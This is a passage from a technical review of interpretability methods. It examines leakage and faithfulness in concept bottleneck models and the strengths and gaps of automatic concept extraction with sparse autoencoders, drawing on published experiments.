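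This also makes corrections dangerous. If a pathologist sees a score of 0.90, agrees that the tumour is high grade and sets the score to 1, the model's estimate of the probability of needing the drug rises from 1% to over 99%, although she has only confirmed what the model already predicted.

Joint training, in which both stages learn at the same time, rewards this arrangement. It minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c) + \mathcal{L}_y(f(g(x)), y)$$

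where $g$ predicts the concepts, $f$ predicts the label from them, $\mathcal{L}_c$ and $\mathcal{L}_y$ are the penalties for errors in each, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. If every high-grade tumour scores 0.99, the average concept penalty for these tumours is 0.010 (using cross-entropy, the standard penalty), but the label layer has to guess, which costs 0.693. Using both 0.90 and 0.99 raises the concept penalty to 0.058 and cuts the label penalty to 0.011. The total is lower for any $\lambda$ below about 14. A larger $\lambda$ may only move the two values closer together, say to 0.98 and 0.99, which a steeper label layer can still tell apart.

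Training encourages leakage mainly because a concept is missing from the list. If "has spread" were on the list, the label layer could get this information from that concept's score. Leakage can still occur when the list is complete. Parisini and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least one of two listed concepts was present. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the score for one concept strongly predicted both the other concept and the label.

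### Leakage with a known missing concept

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured leakage in an artificial task. They drew three independent random numbers and computed seven input features from them. Each concept indicated whether one of the numbers was positive, and the label indicated whether at least two were.

They then trained a bottleneck model jointly with only two of the three concepts. When both are present or both are absent, they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on the missing concept, which is equally likely to be present or absent. A model given only the two true concept labels can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875, and an ordinary network achieved both. The bottleneck model reached an AUC of 0.999.

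The missing concept had to be encoded in the two scores, because the label layer received nothing else. Each score alone predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The concepts are independent, so a score that carried only its own concept would give 0.5. Even in a model with all three concepts, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67.

### Why training the stages separately is not enough

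Unlike joint training, sequential training doesn't reward the concept predictor for encoding information about the label. It trains the predictor first, without the labels, and then fits the label layer to the predictor's scores. The scores may still contain information about the label. In the biopsy example, tumours that have spread might look more typical of high-grade tumours and so get higher scores, and the label layer will use that difference.

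Mahinpei and colleagues use an extreme case to show that concept scores can carry hidden information. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and gave no information about the label. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, but the layer that predicted the label from the concept scores was right 69% of the time. The scores varied with how far each picture was from looking like a 4 or a 5, and this variation followed the main way the digits differ from one another.

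Concepts with no meaning at all leak too. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the pictures at random, by drawing a flat boundary through the space of pixel values and calling one side "present". With such concepts, they predicted whether a digit was even, using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
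| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

How much information leaks also depends on technical choices, such as the range of the predicted concept scores. In another artificial task, the true concept labels gave 74.5% accuracy. Predicted scores gave 95.9% when they could take any value, and 89.5% when the last step mapped them to values between 0 and 1.

Independent training goes further than sequential training by fitting the label layer to the true concept labels. Because these labels are all zeros and ones, the layer can't learn that 0.90 and 0.99 mean different things.

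### Scores that respond to the wrong part of the picture

Leakage concerns what information a concept's score contains. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) studies the related problem of which parts of the input affect that score. In the paper, a model respects locality if changes outside the region that shows a concept don't affect that concept's score. For example, a score for "red fruit" should depend on the fruit, not on the bowl.

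The researchers first used artificial pictures with up to eight places, each holding a triangle or a square independently of the others. The shape in one place therefore gives no information about the shape in another, so using the wrong shape can't improve a network's predictions. For each concept, they kept the relevant shape fixed and searched for the change to the rest of the picture that most altered the network's score for that concept. All the networks had perfect accuracy, but the scores changed by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers, out of a maximum possible change of 1.

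This is a harsh test, because the search can produce pictures unlike any the network would be given in use. Raman and colleagues therefore also covered parts of real photographs. In the bird dataset, covering the relevant body part changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden. The gap was wider in photographs of everyday objects, at 0.144 for relevant parts and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

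The labels probably explain much of the bird result. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* that the dataset's 112 concept labels are assigned per species, so every picture of a species has the same ones. A network can recognise the species from the head and infer the tail colour from that. It would then be predicting the concepts from the species, rather than the species from the concepts.

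Training on more varied combinations of concepts made a concept's score depend less on the other concepts in a picture. Raman and colleagues measured this by comparing pictures that agree on one concept but differ in others. They also prove that if a concept correlates strongly enough with others, a model can predict it accurately from the others alone. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model bases its prediction on the concept itself.

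### Confounders and missing concepts in one causal graph

Other features of an image can confound its concept labels. *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) describes a photograph of a pelagic cormorant that looked green because of the colour of the scene and its reflections. The annotator marked the bird's back as definitely green, although the species rarely has a green back. A network trained on such labels may learn to predict "green back" from green surroundings.

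Their causal graph has five variables: the label $y$, the true concepts $d$, the annotated concepts $c$, the picture $x$ and an unobserved confounder $u$, such as the lighting.

$$y \rightarrow d \rightarrow x, \qquad d \rightarrow c, \qquad u \rightarrow c, \qquad u \rightarrow x, \qquad y \rightarrow x$$

The arrows describe how the data arise, not how the network computes. A species has certain features, which affect both the picture and the annotations. The confounder also affects both, which creates a false link between them. The direct arrow from $y$ to $x$ stands for missing concepts, meaning visible signs of the species that nobody has listed.

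The correction relies on the assumption that the confounder is independent of the label. It has two stages:

1. Replace each picture's concept labels with their average over all pictures of the same species. If green light is equally common for every species, it adds the same amount to every average, and one can subtract it.
2. Train the concept predictor on these averages instead of the original labels, and then predict the species from its output.

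Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable method, with the species label as the instrument. For the cormorant, the corrected model's score for "green back" was 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12. The right species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of pictures, up from 39.5%.

Bahadori and Heckerman deal with missing concepts by fitting a second, unrestricted network to whatever the concepts fail to predict. The improvement in accuracy measures how incomplete the concept list is, much as the completeness score does.

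The independence assumption often fails for the confounders that matter most. If photographs of cormorants usually show green water, the average for cormorants will include it. Similarly, a hospital tag that appears mainly on the X-rays of sick patients depends on the label.

The correction may also increase leakage. A species' averages for 312 concepts together identify that species, so a network trained to predict them is practically learning to predict the species. This could explain some of the gain in accuracy. The averages also erase differences within a species, so the score for a bird with an unusual feature will tend towards what is normal for its species.

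### Yes-or-no concepts

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label layer. In the biopsy example, 0.90 and 0.99 both become 1, which removes the information hidden in the difference between them. Parisini and colleagues say that a model with rounded scores and independent training by definition cannot leak.

Rounding alone does not remove all hidden information, because errors can carry information too. Suppose the concept predictor mistakes some low-grade tumours for high-grade ones, but only when they have spread. A label layer fitted to the rounded predictions could learn to use that pattern, so the layer should learn from the true concept labels instead. As the random concepts showed, a long list of yes-or-no concepts can also reveal a lot about a picture even if none of them means anything.

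Removing the hidden information can greatly reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares bird classifiers trained with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with room for unlisted information identified 73.3%. Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 also discards the model's uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

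A milder approach is to add a penalty when concept scores carry more information from the input than they need. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty reduced leakage in tests that left out some relevant concepts. The penalty limits the hidden information but does not guarantee its removal.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores that measure leakage without removing it. Concept-task leakage compares how much the model's score $s_i$ for a concept and the true concept $c_i$ reveal about the label. In the version that *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses, the leakage $L_i$ is the difference between the two as a share of the uncertainty about the label, or zero if the difference is negative:

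$$L_i = \frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\{\,I(s_i; y) - I(c_i; y),\ 0\,\}$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information $I(c_i; y)$ is how much knowing $c_i$ reduces it. In the biopsy example, a quarter of patients need the drug, so $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true grade removes 0.31 bits, but knowing the model's score removes all 0.81. The leakage is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62.

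The interconcept leakage score applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. It tests whether two predicted concepts contain more information about each other than the true ones do. Parisini and colleagues found that their scores were better than earlier measures at predicting how models behave when people correct the predicted concepts.

A low value can be misleading, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four kinds of model, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck model had a concept-task leakage of 0.052, and two models that represent concepts by vectors had 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth model had only 0.002, but its concept scores were pure because it predicts the label from the picture and not from its concepts.

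The measures can also miss information contained in a combination of scores. Suppose two concepts are both present, and each score is either 0.90 or 0.99. The scores match if the cancer has spread and differ if it has not. If all four combinations are equally common, neither score alone gives any information about the spread or the other score, so both measures are zero. A nonlinear label layer can still determine whether the cancer has spread by comparing the two scores.

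### A separate channel for the rest

Instead of removing the unlisted information, one can give the model an extra channel for it and hope that each concept score then carries only information about its own concept. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in their artificial task by adding one unlabelled score for the missing third concept. It didn't work well, as the two labelled scores still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, down from about 0.75. The extra score predicted it with an average AUC of 0.4, but this average means little because results varied widely between runs, and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, only with the score reversed.

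Channels sometimes work as intended. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the concepts for pictures of clothing were enough to identify some classes, such as trousers, but not to distinguish shirts from T-shirts. The channel's values varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts and hardly at all for trousers, so the model seems to have used the channel mainly where the concepts were not enough.

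A model doesn't have to use the channel so sparingly, and could even ignore its concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on the channel by running the model twice, once normally and once with the channel's value replaced by one that doesn't depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their channels, and that adding a penalty for disagreement during training reduced that reliance.

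Heavy use of the channel doesn't prove that a concept is missing. If the label is the exclusive or of two listed concepts, a linear label layer can't compute it from them, so the model needs the channel even though the list is complete. A high independence score can also mislead, because moving hidden information from the channel into the concept scores lowers the penalty. Debot and Marra treat predictions made from concept scores alone as fully interpretable, but note that this assumes leakage has already been prevented.

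The same trade-off appears in language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose internal state is the sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. Without the residual, every part of the state belongs to some concept, but the model's score on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings fell from 0.36 to 0.31. The developers kept the residual. They point out that concepts account for the whole state without it only because the model was built that way, which doesn't indicate a better decomposition.

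Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop treating all leakage as a fault. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs information that the list leaves out. He calls leakage benign if the model keeps that information separate from the part of each concept that a user can change. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that penalises the model for predicting the wrong label when the true concept values replace its predicted ones.

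His main example is the bird classifier with 73.3% accuracy, which has 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled ones. Its concept predictions were about as good as those of the independently trained model, and correcting them improved its answers. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' label layers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, versus 4.5 for two training runs of the independent model and 2.0 for the large model without the extra term.

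This shows that the concepts affect the output in much the same way in both models, but not that they account for most of the output. Hundreds of small weights on unlabelled scores can together outweigh five large ones, and the gain of nearly 26 percentage points suggests that the unlabelled scores often determine the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such worries that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems wrong, because such a model computes its answer from the listed concepts, so they can explain that answer even when it is incorrect. They just can't explain why a bird belongs to its species. His argument is stronger as a practical one, because people won't use a model that misidentifies half of the birds, and a partial explanation of a more accurate model may be more useful than a full explanation of that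 one.

### Training concepts to be necessary, sufficient and independent

Rountree and colleagues try to control which concepts influence the output. Their method, CCW-Net, wraps a trained network in a new concept layer and output stage. Each concept is a vector $M_j$ whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how. A vector of length zero adds nothing to the output. Let $h(0)$ be the output when all vectors are zero, and $\Delta_j$ the change when only concept $j$ is switched on. Training adds three main requirements:

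- **Necessity:** replacing the vector of an absent concept with one that represents it as present should not change the output.
- **Sufficiency:** the present concepts should give the correct output $Y$ by themselves, so that $h(0) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \Delta_j = Y$.
- **Independence:** the separate effects of all concepts should add up to their joint effect.

If the model misses a concept and a user switches it on, the output should change, but training for the necessity requirement discourages this change. The independence requirement excludes tasks in which one concept's effect depends on another.

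Rountree and colleagues tested the method by swapping concept vectors between similar inputs and measuring how much of the resulting change in output came from concepts that were present. They compared the method with an earlier wrapper that represents each concept by a single number.

| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the added requirements | Earlier wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
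| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |

The earlier wrapper predicted its concepts with at least 90% accuracy in both tasks, but its figures are consistent with all concepts, present or absent, having equal influence. CCW-Net is nearly as good without the added requirements, so most of its advantage comes from its architecture.

On birds, they trained CCW-Net without those requirements and tested it by setting one concept at a time to "absent". Present concepts accounted for 91.3% of the change in output, compared with 41.6% in an ordinary bottleneck model. This test favours CCW-Net, in which an absent concept already has a vector close to zero. Still, absent concepts accounted for more than half of the change in the ordinary model, although setting their scores to 0 should hardly matter if the scores are already low. One possible reason is that the model's label layer uses small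 differences between low scores, as in the biopsy example. Another is that each bird lacks far more of the 112 concepts than it has.

CCW-Net does not remove or measure hidden information. The direction of a concept's vector can carry much more information than the concept's name suggests, and Rountree and colleagues assume that the list of concepts covers the key factors behind the output. When they removed one of the four aircraft concepts, the remaining concepts that were present still carried 79.9% to 94.6% of the effect. The vectors are the only route from the input to the output, so any information the model still had about the missing concept must have passed through vectors with other names.

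## What automatic concept extraction solves and what it leaves

Extraction methods search a network's activations for recurring patterns before anyone names a concept, so they can find a hospital tag even if nobody thought to look for one.

### Clustering pieces of pictures

Besides objecting to human-chosen concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues built an alternative called ACE (automated concept-based explanation). It explains one class of an image network at a time:

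1. Take about 50 pictures of the class and cut each one into segments at three scales, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per picture. Coarse segments tend to show objects, and fine ones show textures and colours.
2. Enlarge every segment to the network's input size and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Group segments with similar activations, and discard those far from the centre of their group. Each group that remains is a candidate concept.
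4. Calculate a TCAV score for each group, with its segments as the concept examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of a widely used network. As one would expect, the word "Police" was important for police vans and the asphalt under them was not. For basketball, however, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The team looked at 50 training pictures of basketball and found jerseys in 48. Someone listing basketball concepts by hand might test the ball, the hoop and the court but miss the jerseys.

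A TCAV score can be high because of confounding, so this result needs to be tested with an intervention. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, and jerseys alone seemed to be enough for it to predict "basketball". This is good evidence that the network responds to jerseys, although a jersey segment may also include part of the player's arm.

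ACE can only find concepts that occupy a region of a picture. It would probably miss the signal that reveals race in chest X-rays, because Gichoya and colleagues could not trace that signal to any one region. ACE also discards rare concepts by design. If grass appears in only one of the police van pictures, its segments are too few to form a group, and step 3 removes them as outliers.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

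Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need segments, so they also work on text. Researchers use them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews one explanation, that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. A layer with 512 neurons can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other. It can hold more if the directions overlap a little, which causes few errors as long as only a few properties are present at once.

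An SAE tries to recover these directions. Let $a$ be the activations for one input. The encoder turns them into a long list of scores $z$, and the decoder turns the scores back into activations $\hat{a}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and each score determines how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt activations. Researchers call a direction together with its score a feature. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

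$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the sum of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version drops this penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest scores for each input.

The dictionaries can be very large. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on a model that represents a text by 3,072 numbers. Their largest dictionary has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active for any one text.

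### The case for discovery

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done badly in some large comparisons. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, describes two from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and those that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. They also found that prompting a model to write about a given concept worked better than increasing the activation of the matching SAE feature.

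Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that in all these tasks the user already knows the concept. This puts an SAE at a disadvantage, because rebuilt activations can't contain more information than the originals. An SAE helps when the user doesn't know what to look for, by listing candidate concepts.

Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

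In the other example, Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggests that the model plans its rhymes, and interventions supported this. Few people would have thought to test for "rabbit" at that position.

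The headline study finds concepts that predict what readers do. This shows that SAEs can generate good hypotheses about the world, and correlation is enough for that purpose. Only the couplet study explains what a model does, which required interventions.

The best argument for SAEs as a discovery tool is that discovery and testing can be separate steps. After finding a candidate concept with an SAE, researchers can test it without relying on the SAE feature, either by labeling the data for that concept directly or by editing the concept in the input. These tests can reveal that the feature was misleading, but they don't help find concepts the SAE missed.

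### Rebuilding activations is not the same as explaining outputs

An SAE's training objective does not include the model's output, so the SAE represents whatever makes up much of the activations, whether or not later layers use it.

In the coloured bars example, suppose the orientation activation is +1 or −1, the colour activation is +3 or −3, the two are unrelated, and the output depends only on orientation. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, leaving out colour adds 9 to the average squared error, and leaving out orientation adds 1. Training will therefore keep colour and drop orientation, even though colour has no effect on the output.

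Shi and colleagues describe a real case that Braun and colleagues published in 2024. In one layer of a language model, the direction along which the activations varied most had almost no effect on the output, except at the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE still used 593 features for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

The same problem affects the older extraction method by Yeh and colleagues, which learns a small set of concept vectors from which a decoder can recover the model's predictions. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) extracted ten such concepts from each of three language models that classify film reviews or news articles. They then set one concept score at a time to zero, rebuilt the activations, and measured the average change in the predicted probabilities,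 which they call impact.

They also propose a fix, HI-Concept, which adds two terms to the training objective. One rewards accurate rebuilding of the activations. The other, the causality loss, rewards concepts whose removal changes the output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cau}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{x} \big|\,h(d(s(x) \text{ with } s_i = 0)) - h(d(s(x)))\,\big|$$

Here $s(x)$ is the list of concept scores, $d$ is the decoder and $h$ is the rest of the model. The table compares the two methods. "Recovered" is the share of the model's predictions that the concepts reproduce.

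| Model and texts | Recovered, Yeh and colleagues | Impact, Yeh and colleagues | Recovered, HI-Concept | Impact, HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, reviews | 84.4% | 0.031 | 88.8% | 0.150 |
| BERT, reviews | 95.8% | 0.050 | 94.5% | 0.104 |
| T5, reviews | 60.2% | 0.000 | 99.5% | 0.094 |
| Small transformer, news | 73.0% | 0.000 | 99.5% | 0.045 |
| BERT, news | 93.5% | 0.025 | 99.9% | 0.058 |
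| T5, news | 0.0% | 0.000 | 99.5% | 0.054 |

The older method's concepts recovered 95.8% of BERT's predictions on film reviews, yet removing one of them changed that figure by only 0.06 percentage points on average. The contrast was even clearer with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data by a few directions. Its ten directions recovered 99.8% of BERT's predictions on news articles, with an impact of 0.001.

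Zhao and colleagues conclude that such concepts are often merely correlated with the output. Redundancy could also explain their low impact. If two of the ten concepts both indicate that a review is negative, the decoder can lose one and still use the other, just as a ship classifier can use the sea when the harbour is removed. Removing concepts in groups would distinguish redundancy from mere correlation.

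High impact is also hard to interpret, because the causality loss trains the decoder along with the concepts. When a concept's score is zero, the decoder can lower the loss by producing activations that BERT converts into a different answer, even if no real text would produce them. The impact is then partly due to the decoder. The results do show that recovering predictions doesn't narrow the choice of concepts much. On BERT and the news articles, HI-Concept recovered 99.92% of predictions with an impact of 0.029 when trained without the causality loss, and 99.90% with an impact of 0.058 when trained with it.

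Zhao and colleagues also had four people mark the words in 100 news articles they thought had caused the model's predictions. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, and the older method gave them 0.41. People would therefore find HI-Concept's explanations plausible, but the model may have relied on other words.

### Switching features off and turning them up

The direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature while the model runs. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and raising it produced a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Raising a feature this way shows that it can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it that way, because raising a feature far beyond its usual range creates activations that the model might never produce by itself.

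Switching a feature off, or ablating it, gives better evidence of how a model normally uses it. Chanin and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied how the language model Gemma-2-2B spells words. One SAE feature seemed to represent "begins with S", since it was active for most such words. For "short", however, it was inactive, and a feature that seemed to represent only that word was active instead. Ablating this second feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6. Ablating any other feature changed this relative score by no more than 0.5. Ablation therefore identified the feature the model used to spell "short", even though that feature's apparent meaning would have been a poor guide to its role.

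An ablation that changes nothing is less informative. Bal (2026) ran tests on a small artificial network in which the true directions were known. In a well-trained dictionary, 22 features closely matched a true direction, but 2 of them stayed at zero whenever the corresponding property was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, as many as 17 matching features stayed at zero. Ablating a feature that is already at zero has no effect, even if the network depends on the property.

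A successful edit doesn't prove that training found the right features either. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose directions were frozen at random values, or held close to their random starting points, while the other parts were trained. On a benchmark that edits features to produce specific changes in a model's output, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison is informative for only one of the layers tested. They also point to a harder test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-2 predicts which of two people receives something. An SAE with frozen random directions controlled GPT-2's answer much less well than a trained one. Comparisons with random directions are therefore worth running for editing tests as well as for completeness scores.

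### What the dictionary leaves out

No sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the activations of a large model perfectly. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, $a - \hat{a}$, is the SAE's error, which researchers call dark matter. If this error were only noise, the features would cover everything of interest, and a larger dictionary would add little.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) show that the error has a lot of structure. They ran three open language models on about 247,000 words and word pieces, and fitted linear regressions to predict an SAE's error from the original activations. They summarize the result as about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length) being linearly predictable. Across SAEs, the regressions accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector and 70% to 95%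 of the variance in its squared length. Shi and colleagues add that the figures for the vector are averages over its components, many of which vary little, so "about half" doesn't necessarily mean half of the total error.

Larger dictionaries made smaller errors, but their errors were mostly large on the same passages as those of smaller dictionaries. In the middle layers of two models, the part of the error that the regressions could not predict stayed about the same when the dictionary grew and the number of active features was held fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part does not consist of features that a larger dictionary would capture. When they trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error, the unpredictable part was harder to reconstruct (59% of its variance remained unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part) and gave features that were harder to describe.

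Both parts affect the model's output. Adding either one back to the rebuilt activations improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size.

How much do SAEs and related methods miss overall? Shi and colleagues collected the published figures:

| Model | Quantity | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance of the activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variance of the activations | 18.6% for an unlimited dictionary, by extrapolation |
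| An 18-layer language model | Influence along paths from input to output | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which researchers found no satisfying explanation | About three quarters |

The second row comes from a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries of different sizes. With $\hat{d}$ features, the unexplained share is

$$0.186 + 2.708\,\hat{d}^{\,-0.317}$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million. The 18.6% that remains is a guess about dictionaries far larger than any in the data.

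Shi and colleagues warn that the quantities in the table are not interchangeable, because they have different denominators and test different things. A 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a part of a representation with little of the variance can have a large influence on the output. It separates the directions to which a language model's choice of words is especially sensitive from the rest of the model's representation of a concept. These directions contained only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for the same part of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was swapped instead. An SAE could therefore explain 90% of the variance and still miss most of what determines an answer.

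Chess allows a more direct check, since the position of every piece is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a network that predicts chess moves and looked for features that match properties of the board. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best SAEs scored 0.48 for how well single features matched the properties, while linear probes fitted to the same activations scored 0.98. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs had no single feature for much of it. The researchers could measure this because they had a list of properties to check against, which someone exploring an unfamiliar model doesn't have.

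### Rare concepts and merged concepts

Automatic extraction has difficulty finding rare concepts, even though it was meant to find the ones people overlook. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the activations whenever it is present. If an SAE leaves it out, the squared error rises by 1 for each input with the concept. The average error then rises by 0.01 if the concept is in one input in 100, but by only 0.000001 if it is in one in a million. Training can almost always reduce the error more by using the feature for a finer version of a common concept, even if the rare concept determines the model's answer every time it appears.

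Experiments support this calculation. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on those activations. When some directions were much more common than others, two popular types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Shi and colleagues report that other types found up to 43%. Engels and colleagues cite 2024 work from Anthropic on real models, in which the frequency of a chemical element, city, animal or food predicted whether an SAE learned that concept.

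Concepts that always occur together cause a different problem. Suppose every photograph with a bed also has a bedside lamp, and that the network represents them by two directions at right angles, $v_{\text{bed}}$ and $v_{\text{lamp}}$, each with length 1 and strength 1. An SAE with a feature for each rebuilds the activations perfectly, with scores of 1 and 1. An SAE with a single merged feature can use the direction

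$$v = \frac{v_{\text{bed}} + v_{\text{lamp}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

with a score of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This also gives $v_{\text{bed}} + v_{\text{lamp}}$, so the error is zero in both cases. But the merged version has a penalty of 1.41 instead of 2, needs one active feature instead of two, and leaves a place in the dictionary free. Every term in the objective favours merging or is indifferent.

If the classifier uses only the bed, ablating the merged bed-and-lamp feature will still lower the score for "bedroom". A user who looks at the feature's pictures will see beds with lamps and may conclude that the lamp matters. The dictionary then has the same confounding as human-chosen examples. An ablation test can't separate the two concepts because it removes both, so one would have to edit the lamp out of a photograph to test them separately.

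Real concepts rarely coincide perfectly, but a few exceptions don't solve the problem. Suppose that 95 of 100 beds have a lamp beside them and 5 don't, and that no lamp appears without a bed. With separate features for "bed" and "lamp", the scores over all 100 photographs add up to 95 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 195. An SAE could instead have one feature for "bed with lamp" and another for "bed without lamp". This dictionary also rebuilds the activations perfectly, but its scores add up to only 95 × 1.41 + 5 × 1 = 139. None of its features is active for all beds, and the "bed without lamp" feature, whose direction is exactly "bed", is inactive for 95% of them.

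Researchers call this absorption, and it happened to the feature for words beginning with S. In a wider test on first letters, Chanin and colleagues measured average absorption rates of up to about 35%. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features.

The number of features in a dictionary is a poor estimate of how many concepts a model has, because extra features don't always correspond to extra concepts. Makelov and colleagues generated data with only two true groups. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features achieved a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two features.

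### Different runs, different dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random numbers. As a result, "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features" (the title of a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose). Two users who explain the same model with the same method can get different lists of concepts, even though neither chose them.

The size of the difference depends on the SAE and its training objective. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues (2025) compared two small dictionaries, each with 3,072 features, and found that 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output differed between runs, while ordinary ones were stable. The change that removed 593 useless features from the dictionary may therefore also make it somewhat less reproducible. Adding a requirement to match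 activations in later layers restored the stability.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that fail to reappear across runs had weak effects on the model and mostly responded to rare details of wording, while the stable ones carried most of the information needed for predictions. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same small subspaces in every run. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe all of it, so two runs may find the same plane but divide it into different features. A description of the whole plane could then apply across runs even if descriptions of individual features don't.

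Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a more optimistic theory. They assume that a model builds its representation of each input from a fixed set of "atomic" features, using only a few at a time. Under further assumptions, they prove that larger and larger dictionaries recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most frequent. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least frequent. A dictionary with $m$ features is certain to recover atom $i$ if

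$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. An atom must be frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit into the dictionary. On this view, SAEs differ partly because each recovers a different portion of the same set.

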